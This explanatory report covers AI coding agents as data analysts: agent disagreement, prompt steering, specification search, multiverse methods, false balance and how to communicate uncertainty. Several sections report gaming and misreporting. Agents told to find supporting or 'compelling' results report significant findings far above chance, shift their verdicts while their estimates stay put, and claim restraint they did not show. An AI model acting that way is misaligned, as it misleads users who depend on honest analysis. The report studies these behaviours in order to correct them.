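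An AI system can follow the list by having one process remove the estimates and conclusions from each study before another judges the methods. The model judging the methods may still have memorized a famous result. Its developers can test whether results affect its decision by attaching opposite invented results to the same study description and checking whether the decision changes.

In the county multiverse, carrying an employer's last figure forward isn't defensible, because a restaurant that had closed would still count as employing its staff. Ignoring earlier growth isn't defensible either, because it attributes to the wage rise a difference that existed before it. Dropping the employers that stopped responding and estimating their figures from similar employers are both defensible, because nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

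Four of the twelve specifications remain. The two comparisons with neighbours give +0.3 and +1.0 points, and the two with the nation give −0.5 and −2.0. The range has shrunk from 5 points to 3, but the sign still depends on the choice of comparison group, which the checklist can't settle.

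## What happens when AI agents analyse the data

A *coding agent* is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the output and decides what to do next without help. It could run the county's four remaining specifications in minutes. A chatbot with this ability can analyse the county's data itself instead of summarising what others have published. But its analysis is only one specification, and another agent, or the same agent on another day, might choose a different one. Researchers have therefore begun to run many-analysts studies with agents in place of people.

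### How much agents disagree

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran four language models 4,946 times on three data sets, including the red card data. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, but let them choose how to clean the data, which variables to control for and what type of model to use. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. The remaining runs still gave different answers, even though they were estimating the same quantity. One question, tested on an American election survey, was whether people who watch more television news have policy views that better match their political label. Runs that passed the audit found effects in both directions.

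In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) traced such disagreement to particular choices. They gave 150 agents running Anthropic's Claude models ten years of trading records for a large US stock fund and asked, among other things, whether trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it grew about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that it fell about 4.6% a year. Within each group, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most 0.25 percentage points, so the choice of measure explained 95% of the variance.

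Both answers are right, because people traded fewer of the fund's shares over the decade but each share was worth more. The disagreement again came from an unstated estimand. Other disagreements had no single source. On whether the market had become more efficient, no analytic choice explained more than 17% of the variance.

Agents running the same model also tended to choose the same measure. There are two standard ways to measure efficiency, the autocorrelation of price changes and the variance ratio. All 50 agents running Opus used the variance ratio, while 87 of the 100 running Sonnet used autocorrelation.

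Gao and Xiao then tried to bring the agents' estimates closer together. First, each agent received written reviews from other AI models and could revise its work. After this, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but about as many moved away from the middle of the group as towards it, and the spread hardly changed. Next, each agent saw the five top-rated reports. This often cut the spread among agents using the same measure by 80% or more, but largely because agents copied what they saw. The top reports used a mixture of volume measures. According to an earlier version of the study, *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026), 78 of the 90 agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. The overall spread in volume estimates was as wide as before.

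Agents may still disagree less than people do. Serafin Grundl compared coding agents with economists on the same causal questions, apparently taken from the DACA study. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), the two groups had similar median estimates, but the economists' estimates had wider tails. AI reviewers ranked the economists' work below that of all three AI systems, whichever model did the reviewing. Perhaps the agents' work was better, but AI reviewers may also prefer work that resembles their own.

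### Whether a user can steer the result

Users often reveal what they believe, and Miao and colleagues tested whether that is enough to change an analysis. They gave some agents a short paragraph stating a pro-immigration view and others one stating an anti-immigration view, and asked all the agents to analyse the welfare surveys rigorously. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten models, saw the results after each round, and picked one of the 100 models to report. The two groups' reported estimates differed by 2.0 points on average, which is 72% of the 2.8-point gap between human teams. Other researchers dispute what the human gap means. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the immigration figures so that no real relationship remained, the gap between the two groups of agents was still 0.8 points.

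According to the agents' logs, the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round, and the gap widened as they went on. For example, two agents got similar negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took its estimate as evidence that immigration weakens support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent attributed its estimate to differences between countries and decided to control for them. Either reaction is reasonable, but an agent that questions only unwelcome results will tend to reach the conclusion it favours. The agents widened the gap further at the end, when they chose which model to report.

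An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reports (86%) on this question and three others, about coffee, social media and gut bacteria. In a sample of 40 reports, 31 (78%) were passed by most of the human experts on their panel. These figures are weaker evidence of quality than they look. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 (70%), but two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random would also agree about 70% of the time, since 0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 ≈ 0.70. Miao and colleagues use a statistic designed for such lopsided ratings and call the agreement moderate. The reviewers also saw only a summary of each method, so they couldn't tell how many other models the agent had tried.

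Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the same surveys in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* and got a different result. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each with a neutral prompt and 20 times each with a prompt saying that the agent believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate barely changed, going from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. But when the prompt told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code's verdicts changed a great deal.

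| Experiment | What the prompts said | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Pro- or anti-immigration belief | One estimate picked from 100 | Gap of 2.0 points |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Anti-immigration belief or none | Average of all estimates | No detectable change |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Select supporting results, or no such instruction | Share of verdicts in support | Claude Code: 10% to 90%; Codex: 15% to 25% |
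| Bertran and colleagues | Hypothesis is plausible or implausible | Share of verdicts in support | Modest difference |
| Bertran and colleagues | Maximise the evidence in favour, or be sceptical | Share of verdicts in support | 34 to 66 points higher |

All of these experiments are consistent with explicit instructions having a large effect. They conflict on the effect of stated beliefs, and the most likely explanation is that the researchers measured different things. Suppose an agent runs 100 models whose estimates average zero and reports the one at −0.02. Miao and colleagues would record the reported estimate, −0.02, while Alizadeh and colleagues would record the average, zero.

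That can't be the whole explanation, because the models Miao's agents explored also diverged before the final choice. Those agents had ten chances to react to their own results, whereas Alizadeh's had to write a plan first. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposite beliefs, which should produce about twice the difference that comparing one belief with none would. The choice of developer probably matters less, since Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with an earlier model in Codex. Settling this would require changing one feature at a time, for instance by giving Alizadeh's agents ten rounds or asking them to pick a single estimate.

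### When the estimates stay put and the verdict moves

Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs with the neutral prompt and in 18 of 20 when told to select supporting results. The change was mainly in how it described its results, because the share of its estimates that were negative and significant rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included a rule, set in advance, for what would count as support, such as significant negative estimates for at least four of the six survey questions. With the instruction to select, 8 of 20 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without one supported the hypothesis.

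But their own counts suggest that a rule is not enough. Eighteen runs supported the hypothesis and only 12 had no rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have supported it. With the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule supported it. An agent that writes its own rule after reading the user's instruction can write a lenient one, or reinterpret it later. One run, for example, adopted a rule based on how many estimates were negative, whether or not they were significant. It would be safer if someone who hasn't seen the instruction wrote the rule and a separate program applied it to the estimates.

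People who check only an agent's numbers would miss this problem, as would those who read only its summary, which is probably more common. A chatbot that analyses data should state its estimate and the rule it used to reach a verdict, so that the user can check whether the verdict follows from the estimate.

### Correcting for an agent's search

An agent can produce misleading results even without a political opinion. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four newer agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the usual false-positive rate of 5%.

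Their remedy uses something that people can't do, which is to forget an analysis and start again. They reset the agent and rerun it many times on random subsets of the data. On each subset they check whether the agent picks the same analysis, and whether that analysis gives a result at least as impressive as the original. The *selection multiplier*, λ, compares the two:

λ = (how often the agent picks the analysis when its result looks that good) / (how often it picks the analysis overall)

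By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03. It picks the same analysis in 60% of the subsets where that analysis gives a p-value that low, but in only 20% of all subsets. Then λ is 60/20 = 3, the corrected p-value is 0.09, and the result is no longer significant. If the agent picks the analysis equally often whatever the result, λ is 1 and no correction is needed.

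On the immigration data, one OpenAI model explicitly tried to restrain its search but still had a multiplier of 2.42, which would turn a p-value of 0.03 into 0.07. So an agent's statement that it didn't go looking for a result is not reliable evidence. In simulations, the correction brought false alarms down to nearly 5%. The correction assumes that the user wrote the prompt without seeing any results, so it doesn't cover someone who keeps rewording a request until they like the answer. It also can't fix an analysis biased for other reasons, such as a poor comparison group.

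### Charting the range with agents

The same cheap labour can show a reader how much a published result depends on its authors' choices. The 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's pilot mostly rediscovered the same few choices, so the two researchers designed a system that lists the choices once and then runs the combinations. They call it *agentic multiverse analysis*. It divides the work so that no agent checks its own:

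1. **Reproduce.** An agent recomputes the paper's main result from its data and code. If it fails, the process stops.
2. **Enumerate.** A second agent lists the analytic choices and the options for each, typically well over 100 options per paper.
3. **Screen.** A third agent rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid, and decides how to test for significance. It does this before anyone runs the alternative specifications.
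4. **Run.** A fourth agent writes a program that runs a grid of about 100 to 250 combinations.
5. **Cross-check.** A fifth agent reviews the program, and serious errors block the results until someone fixes them.

Other agents compare the findings with the paper and write the report. A person reviews the set-up before the run and judges what the results mean. In one case, the cross-check found that the real effect had contaminated a placebo test, which is supposed to show no effect.

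Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 and about three hours of agent time per paper. The table shows how often the valid specifications supported the published conclusion in four of these papers.

| Paper | Same sign | Same sign and significant | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | Effect is real but about half the published size |
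| C | 95% | 3% | Published margin of error is too small |
| E | 22% | 0% | Result depends on a poor comparison group |
| J | 93% | 47% | "Effect" appears before the action that supposedly caused it |

Paper E studied something that places adopted at different times. Its result came entirely from comparing new adopters with earlier ones. The earlier adopters may still have been changing in response, so they don't show what would have happened without adoption. When the agents removed those comparisons, most estimates changed sign.

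Paper J shows why the percentages aren't enough to judge a paper. Almost half of its specifications, a fairly high share, gave a significant result in the published direction, but 90 of those 91 also showed an effect before the action took place. The groups must have differed already, so agreement among these specifications is no reason to believe the paper.

Five of the ten papers made an explicit claim about their robustness or diagnostics that their data did not support. One said that calculating standard errors differently didn't change the results, but every main result lost significance. An AI system summarising a paper should therefore not repeat "the results are robust" as a finding unless it can see the checks.

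The system's verdicts also depend on which model runs it. When a model from another developer repeated the whole process, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For one paper, 10% of the specifications supported the conclusion in the first version and 46% in the second, because none of the second model's specifications controlled for a pre-existing trend. For another, the figures were 0% and 38%, because the two models chose different significance tests. The ten papers aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often published research is fragile.

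### How unusual a reported result is

Someone with a single published estimate may want to know whether it is typical of what other analysts would have found. The *m-value*, which Miao and colleagues propose, is the probability that an analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and imagines new data, while an m-value keeps the data fixed and imagines a new analysis. The two-sided version is

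m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below the reported result) and (share at or above it)

To estimate it, agents with opposing and neutral personas run many analyses, and an AI reviewer removes those with major errors.

Suppose agents produce 500 acceptable analyses of the county's wage rise, of which 400 compare the county with its neighbours and 100 compare it with the nation. A newspaper reports a loss of 2.5 points. Ten of the national comparisons give a loss at least that large, and none of the other 490 analyses do. That is 2% of the analyses, so m is 0.04, and the newspaper's figure looks like an outlier.

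Now suppose the agents had instead made 100 comparisons with neighbours and 400 with the nation. If a tenth of the national comparisons again give a loss that large, the share is 40/500, or 8%, and m is 0.16. The newspaper's result no longer looks unusual, although its data and analysis are the same. An m-value describes where a result falls among the analyses that certain agents tend to run. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this when they define it relative to a stated set of analyses. It has the same weakness as treating each specification in a multiverse as a vote.

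They built such a set for immigration and welfare from 4,392 specifications for about $100, and 71% of the estimates were negative. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned 2.8 times the width of a typical confidence interval, so the choice of analysis mattered more than sampling error. Of the results human teams had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if people chose analyses the way the agents did.

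Miao and colleagues take the excess as a sign of selective reporting. That is possible, but about 20% of the human specifications used methods that the agents never tried, which could account for the whole excess. A rare analysis can also be the right one. In the simulated study of inflammation and depression, an analyst who correctly left out fatigue would look unusual if most agents controlled for it. A low m-value is a good reason to ask why an analyst made an uncommon choice, but it doesn't show that the choice was wrong.

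### Choices that a fixed list misses

A chart of the possible analyses can only show choices that someone has recorded. Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into categories written in advance. For one group of 207 red card analyses, a third of the 1,120 decisions they extracted didn't fit any category. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that builds the list of categories from the analysts' code instead.

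ForkSCOPE uses a language model to find each decision in each program and to group identical decisions that have different names. The model classes two options as alternatives if a competent analyst could not use both in the same analysis. For example, dropping players with no skin-tone rating and estimating their ratings are alternatives, but either can be combined with any type of regression. The system refers uncertain cases to a person.

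Balaji and colleagues applied it to 204 of the agents' analyses and 19 by the original human teams. They found 317 separate choices. Only 17 of these came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and substantially divided them. Among the agents' analyses, these 17 choices predicted about 26% of the variation in verdicts but only 3% of the variation in the size of the estimates. The most influential choice was how to calculate standard errors, which can change whether a result is significant without changing the estimate.

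Reading the code matters because written reports leave out many analytic decisions. Only about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code could be recovered from their reports, and about 53% of those in the human teams' code. Such omissions make results hard to reproduce exactly. Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce 72 published coefficients. Agents given only a description of the methods matched at best about 1% exactly, though they got the sign and significance right for roughly 70% to 80%. When given the original code, they matched essentially all of them.

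### When agents agree for the wrong reason

The main risk in all these uses is that agents built on one model may agree because they share its tendencies. When Gao and Xiao repeated their pilot with 35 Codex agents, 34 measured trading volume in shares, and the interquartile range fell from 10.7 points to 1.7. Someone who ran only Codex would have seen near-agreement that trading had declined, and might never have learned that it had grown when measured in dollars.

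All 150 Claude agents estimated change over time by fitting a straight-line trend. In the human finance study, 58% of teams instead used the relative change from one period to the next. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents to fit a trend. In the immigration experiment, only 5% to 10% of the agents' runs used all the available countries or included Eastern Europe, while 15% to 25% of human teams did. A smaller spread in agents' results is therefore not evidence of greater accuracy, since the agents may all have left out the same reasonable analysis.

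Running more agents doesn't solve this. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *r*, then *n* agents are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 agents are worth about two independent analysts, and 1,000 agents are still worth about two.

Using different models helps more, if they tend to make different choices. Gao and Xiao recommend combining the lists of choices that several models propose, because in every case they saw, the model that missed an important choice made the paper look more robust than it was. Subject experts can add options that no model suggests. Testing agents on simulated data with a known effect would also help, because it would show whether agents that agree are right.

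A chatbot with time for only four analyses of the county should run the four defensible ones, not its favourite one four times.

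## Deciding how much disagreement to report

The four defensible analyses of the county's wage rise give estimates of −2.0, −0.5, +0.3 and +1.0 points. The chatbot could tell the resident that the effect is small, that the question is open, or that the answer depends on the comparison group. The right reply depends on the kind of disagreement among the estimates and on how large an effect would have to be to matter to the resident.

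### Sorting the disagreement

The system should first discard analyses that fail the checklist and group the rest by the question they answer. Within each group, it looks at the range of the estimates, including their margins of error. It doesn't count the analyses on each side as votes. The result will usually be one of these five:

1. The answers differ because the questions do. The system should answer each question. Germany's raw pay gap of 16% and its adjusted gap of about 6% are an example, since neither figure casts doubt on the other.
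2. The analyses agree on the direction but not on the size. The system should give the direction and the range. The top 1%'s share of US pre-tax income rose by about 4 points between 1979 and 2019 on one leading estimate and by 8 on another.
3. The results scatter closely around zero. The system should say that any effect is small. In the immigration and welfare study, nearly all the estimates were tiny, even though the teams' verdicts conflicted.
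4. Defensible analyses give large effects in opposite directions. The system should say that the question is unresolved and name the choice that decides the answer. In Leamer's data on US states, each execution seemed to prevent as many as 26 murders or cause as many as 12, depending on what the analyst controlled for.
5. The dissent rests on an error or a few outliers. The system should state the finding plainly and explain the dissent briefly. Humans are causing global warming, and about 97% of publishing climate scientists agree. The Leipzig Declaration of 1995 claimed to refute that consensus, but according to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields and 12 denied having signed it.

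The same estimates can call for different answers, because what counts as a small effect depends on who is asking. Each estimate for the county has a margin of 1 point either way, so the plausible effects run from −3 to +2. An AI can tell a resident who wants to know whether the wage rise wrecked the local economy that any effect was small. It should tell a county official for whom half a point of employment matters that the question is unresolved and that the answer depends on the choice of comparison group.

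Some results don't fit the list. If the defensible estimates ran from −0.2 to +4 points, they would differ in direction, but all of them would rule out a large loss of jobs. The system should report that, because knowing which effects are ruled out is often more useful than knowing which are still possible. If the problem is too little data, the system should say so instead of describing a dispute.

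### What false balance does to readers

Journalists presented a settled question as an open one long before chatbots existed. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, sampled 636 articles on global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that discussed whether humans contribute to it, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the views that humans contribute and that natural variation explains the warming. 35% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, 6% presented only the human contribution, and 6% emphasised doubts about it. In every year from 1990 on, balanced accounts were significantly more common in the newspapers than in scientific reports.

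*Balance as bias* also counted balanced coverage of what governments should do as biased. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post, accepts that newspapers misrepresented the science but objects that the study confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. That is a fair criticism. An AI system can state plainly what is causing the warming and still give several views on whether a government should make emission cuts mandatory, since that also depends on values.

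Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether balance misleads people, which counting articles can't show. The conditions should have made its effect easy to resist. In the first three experiments, people saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated the film's overall score. Some also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative. In the version that made people rate each excerpt, those who read the excerpts estimated an average score of 84 out of 100 for the good films, compared with 89 among those who saw only the counts. Both groups estimated about 54 for the mediocre films.

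Koehler then used real answers from a panel of prominent US economists.

| Statement put to the panel | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times makes consumers better off | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why US median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
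| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Each of 393 participants saw the percentages for one statement, and about half also read one comment from an economist on each side. For the first two statements, where the experts agreed most, the comments made people see much less agreement among the economists and made them less willing to let the experts' view guide policy, even though they had the exact percentages. For the other two, the comments made little difference. The effect was less clear when Koehler asked how many of 20 further economists would agree, which suggests that the comments changed people's general impression more than their numerical estimates.

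Han, Snook and Day (2024), in *Not every story has two sides*, found the same pattern among 254 people on a different subject, a police interrogation tactic that implies a suspect will be treated leniently. Reading two opposing arguments made people think experts agreed less, especially when the true agreement was high.

Researchers have also tested remedies, such as a *weight-of-evidence statement*, which tells readers where most experts stand. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo (2021) found that contrarian views made people perceive less consensus, whether or not the views came from an expert. The views did not have this effect on people who then read a weight-of-evidence statement. This need not conflict with Koehler's finding that exact percentages were not enough. Everyone in his experiments saw the percentages, so his results show only that adding two opposing comments makes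 the percentages less effective. Giving the percentages may still be much better than leaving them out.

In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 people, mostly students, a mock television debate about a vaccine against an invented disease. The debate made people less willing to get vaccinated. Changing the debate from three advocates and three opponents of the vaccine to five advocates and one opponent didn't reliably help. A short warning about false balance before the debate did help, but only slightly. A rebuttal of the opponent's claims helped more than the warning on every measure. An AI system should therefore explain why the dissent fails rather than list more scientists who reject it.

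Even a debunked claim can do some harm to people who know the true figure. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalysed an experiment in which 207 Americans saw a chart showing that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. A week later, half of them saw a discredited petition denying it, supposedly signed by 31,487 American "scientists". Those who saw the petition then estimated the consensus at 83% on average, compared with 90% for the others. In a second experiment with 755 people, the figures were 63% and 72%. The petition had smaller effects on what people believed about the climate itself. The system has little reason to mention the petition unless the user does, in which case it can point out that, by the petition's own count, fewer than a third of the signatories had a PhD.

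False balance is still common in the news. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, describes how the media treated the US president's September 2025 warnings about the painkiller and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

There is less evidence about whether chatbots do the same when a user sounds doubtful. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) collected 135,000 responses from three small open models to questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution. None of the models shifted to false balance when the user voiced scepticism, and one, Llama, asserted the consensus on climate about three times as often. But it also rebutted vaccine myths more weakly. The main measure counted certain kinds of wording, and these models are far less capable than the leading ones, so the results are weak evidence about the chatbots that most people use.

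### How much evidence is enough

An AI system that states some findings plainly and hedges others needs a standard for how much evidence a plain statement requires. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Rudner (1953) argued that no such standard can be free of values. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we demand more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

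A little algebra makes the point precise. Suppose a claim has probability *p* of being true, accepting it if it is false costs *A*, and rejecting it if it is true costs *B*. Accepting it then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pB*. Accepting is the better choice when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If selling a poisonous drug is 99 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the company should be more than 99% sure that the drug is safe before selling it. If selling defective buckles is only as bad as throwing away good ones, it needs to be just over 50% sure that the buckles are good. We can use data to estimate these probabilities, but not to decide how bad each mistake would be.

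Values can also influence an analysis before anyone reaches a verdict. Douglas is one of the best-known defenders of this view, which she argues for in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. In earlier work on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, she identified several points where values can enter. Researchers must set a significance level, interpret ambiguous data, and choose between a model in which low doses are harmless and one in which the harm shrinks with the dose but never disappears. Analytic choices like these produce a multiverse, and each one makes either false alarms or missed dangers more likely.

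One reply is that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis and let other people decide what to do. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, and so must still decide whether the evidence for that is strong enough. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) gives a better version of the reply. Scientists don't have to give a probability, because they can weaken a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it, for instance by giving a range, an order of magnitude or a conditional statement. Betz's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, which tells its authors to use a less precise kind of statement when the evidence doesn't support a more precise one. Betz argues that once a claim is weak enough, doubting it is like doubting that the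 external world exists, and the consequences of error no longer matter.

The county's results can be stated conditionally: "If the neighbouring counties are a fair comparison, employment rose slightly; if the nation is, it fell by up to 2 points." Apart from sampling error, this statement is safe, and it doesn't depend on how anyone feels about lost jobs.

But the data don't determine how far to weaken a claim. Saying that the effect was between −50 and +50 points is even safer, but useless. *Reply to MacGillivray* makes this objection, arguing that even a qualified prediction has to balance the aim of saying true things, which favours saying more, against the aim of avoiding error, which favours hedging. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, adds that advisers often have to make value judgements because of the form in which they must give their advice. A chat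 reply read on a phone is a very restrictive form.

Both arguments are stronger when an AI system answers millions of people. A doctor can adjust her standard of evidence to the patient in front of her, but a chatbot often doesn't know who is asking or why. If it gives a verdict, it applies the same trade-off between errors to everyone. This supports Betz's case for reporting a range, which lets a restaurant owner and a union official each make their own trade-off.

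Errors are also much harder to notice when everyone gets their answers from one source. Suppose a million people ask about a claim that is 90% likely to be true. If they consult 1,000 advisers who each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 100,000 people will get a wrong answer, and they can discover this by talking to the other 900,000. If one AI system tells everyone that the claim is true, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 10% chance that everybody does. The expected number of wrong answers is the same, but if the system is wrong, nobody has a right answer to compare theirs with. The system should therefore say that the claim is "probably" true.

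Hedging can also do harm at this scale. If needless doubt about a vaccine led one reader in 200 to skip it, a million hedged answers would leave 5,000 more people unvaccinated. Hedging is not always cautious, and Rudner is right that somebody has to weigh the two kinds of error.

Betz's method still handles most of the problem, because a system that reports a range of results and the analytic choice behind it rarely needs to say which result is right. Developers must still decide such things as how small an effect must be to count as small, which finding goes in the first sentence, and when to leave out a dissenting view. They can write these decisions down in advance and apply the same standard to claims that help the left and claims that help the right. Rudner similarly asked scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make. A user's stakes, when known, should affect the advice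 but not the description of the evidence. A pregnant woman and a student writing an essay should get the same account of the research on paracetamol, even if the woman also needs to hear about the risks of leaving a fever untreated.

### When the experts may share a political slant

So far, this report has treated expert agreement as a sign that a question is settled. Some users will object that academics lean to the left, so their consensus on a political subject shows little more than their politics. The experiments on reviewers give this objection some support, and a field in which nearly everyone shares an outlook may never test certain assumptions. But a shared outlook doesn't make a conclusion false, and an AI system can check several things before it accepts or rejects the objection.

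An AI can start with the exact statement that the experts agreed to. In one survey of scientists in Argentina, only 78% agreed with a statement that Covid-19 is caused by a virus. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* describes a follow-up that avoided the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" and said that scientific evidence shows a virus causes Covid-19. Of the 143 scientists who replied, 142 agreed and one was neutral. If wording can move the result by about 20 points on such a settled question, a headline agreement figure on immigration or policing means little without the exact statement. The response rate also matters, since 434 of the 577 scientists contacted for the follow-up didn't answer.

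A more direct check is whether agreement crosses political lines. Suppose that 90% of the researchers in a field accept some finding, and that 80% of them are on the left. The headline figure is compatible with very different situations:

| | Left-wing researchers who accept it | Right-wing researchers who accept it | Overall | If both camps counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 95% | 70% | 90% | 82.5% |
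| Field B | 100% | 50% | 90% | 75% |

In field A, most left-wing and right-wing researchers accept the finding, so politics can't be the main reason for the consensus. In field B, the right-wing researchers are evenly split, so the system should rely less on the headcount and more on the studies. Even there, the gap between the two groups doesn't prove that the left-wing researchers are biased. The right-wing researchers may be biased instead, or the evidence may have changed some people's politics.

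Independence matters for experts, as it does for specifications and AI agents. The system can trace citations to see whether the experts all rely on the same few studies, and then assess those studies against the checklist with their results hidden.

An AI should not fully trust its own judgement here. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) argues that scientists dismiss fringe work quickly because of knowledge they absorb through long face-to-face contact with other experts. Language models learn from text, so they may mistake a polished fringe paper for a serious one. This worry is weaker when the AI can rerun the analysis, but it is a good reason not to overrule a field because a paper is well written. The AI should depart from a consensus only when it can identify a specific fault that others can check.

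Users may suspect the AI of political bias too. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to change the minds of 2,144 Americans who disagreed with a consensus among economists. It was less persuasive when people had read a warning that it was biased towards the other party. Appealing to authority is unlikely to persuade someone who distrusts both the experts and the AI, but the AI can show what it checked. If a user says that economists only like carbon taxes because they are left-wing, it can reply that the organisers of Koehler's panel chose members with different political affiliations, and that 93% of those who gave an opinion agreed that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules. It should add that this agreement doesn't settle how much a country should cut its emissions.

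## Wording the answer

Once an AI system has decided how much disagreement to report, it has to choose words that readers will understand as intended. Scientists, officials and journalists often leave uncertainty out because they expect that mentioning it will reduce the public's trust in them. In experiments, trust fell slightly when people saw a numerical range and more when they read a vague warning.

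### How readers react to uncertainty

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They gave 1,122 people a short text with an estimate from an official report. One text put the number of unemployed people in the UK at 1,484,000. Some readers saw only that figure, some also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and some read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other texts were about global warming and tigers in India. The table shows the average ratings for all three topics on seven-point scales.

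| What followed the estimate | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.14 | 4.52 |
| A numerical range | 4.78 | 4.31 |
| A sentence saying it could be higher or lower | 5.82 | 3.51 |

The small drop in trust with the range could be due to chance. Across four such experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reported similar results for ranges in a study that showed Covid-19 statistics to 10,519 people.

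The sentence probably reduced trust more because it puts no limit on the error. The unemployment range was less than 5% either way, but a reader who sees only "somewhat higher or lower" can't know that. Even with a range, a reader who had taken the figure as exact should trust it a little less.

The pattern held for a politically sensitive number, the UK's net migration from the EU, where the vague sentence lowered trust in the figure but the range didn't. People with positive and negative views of immigration reacted to the uncertainty in the same way. Most readers didn't recognize words such as "around" and "estimated" as signs of uncertainty. In another experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range made little difference to how uncertain the number seemed. People may need help to tell whether a range is wide, so a chatbot should say what the range means, for instance that it includes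 both a loss and a gain of jobs.

Readers seem to react worse to disagreement among experts than to a range or a probability. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 48 publications by the kind of uncertainty they tested. *Technical uncertainty* is a range or a probability, while *consensus uncertainty* is disagreement among experts or conflict in the evidence. Consensus uncertainty had negative effects, such as weaker belief in a finding, in 17 publications and positive effects in none. The review reports no negative effects of technical uncertainty, although its table lists one from a 1995 study of chemical hazards, in which technical uncertainty made the source seem less expert but increased trust in it.

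In several of the 17 publications, the only negative effect was that people thought scientists were less certain. That impression is harmful when scientists agree, as they do that vaccines don't cause autism, but it is correct when the question is open. The difference between the effects of technical and consensus uncertainty may also be smaller than the review suggests. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that both kinds slightly worsened attitudes, by 0.15 standard deviations for technical uncertainty and 0.12 for consensus uncertainty, and that neither affected credibility.

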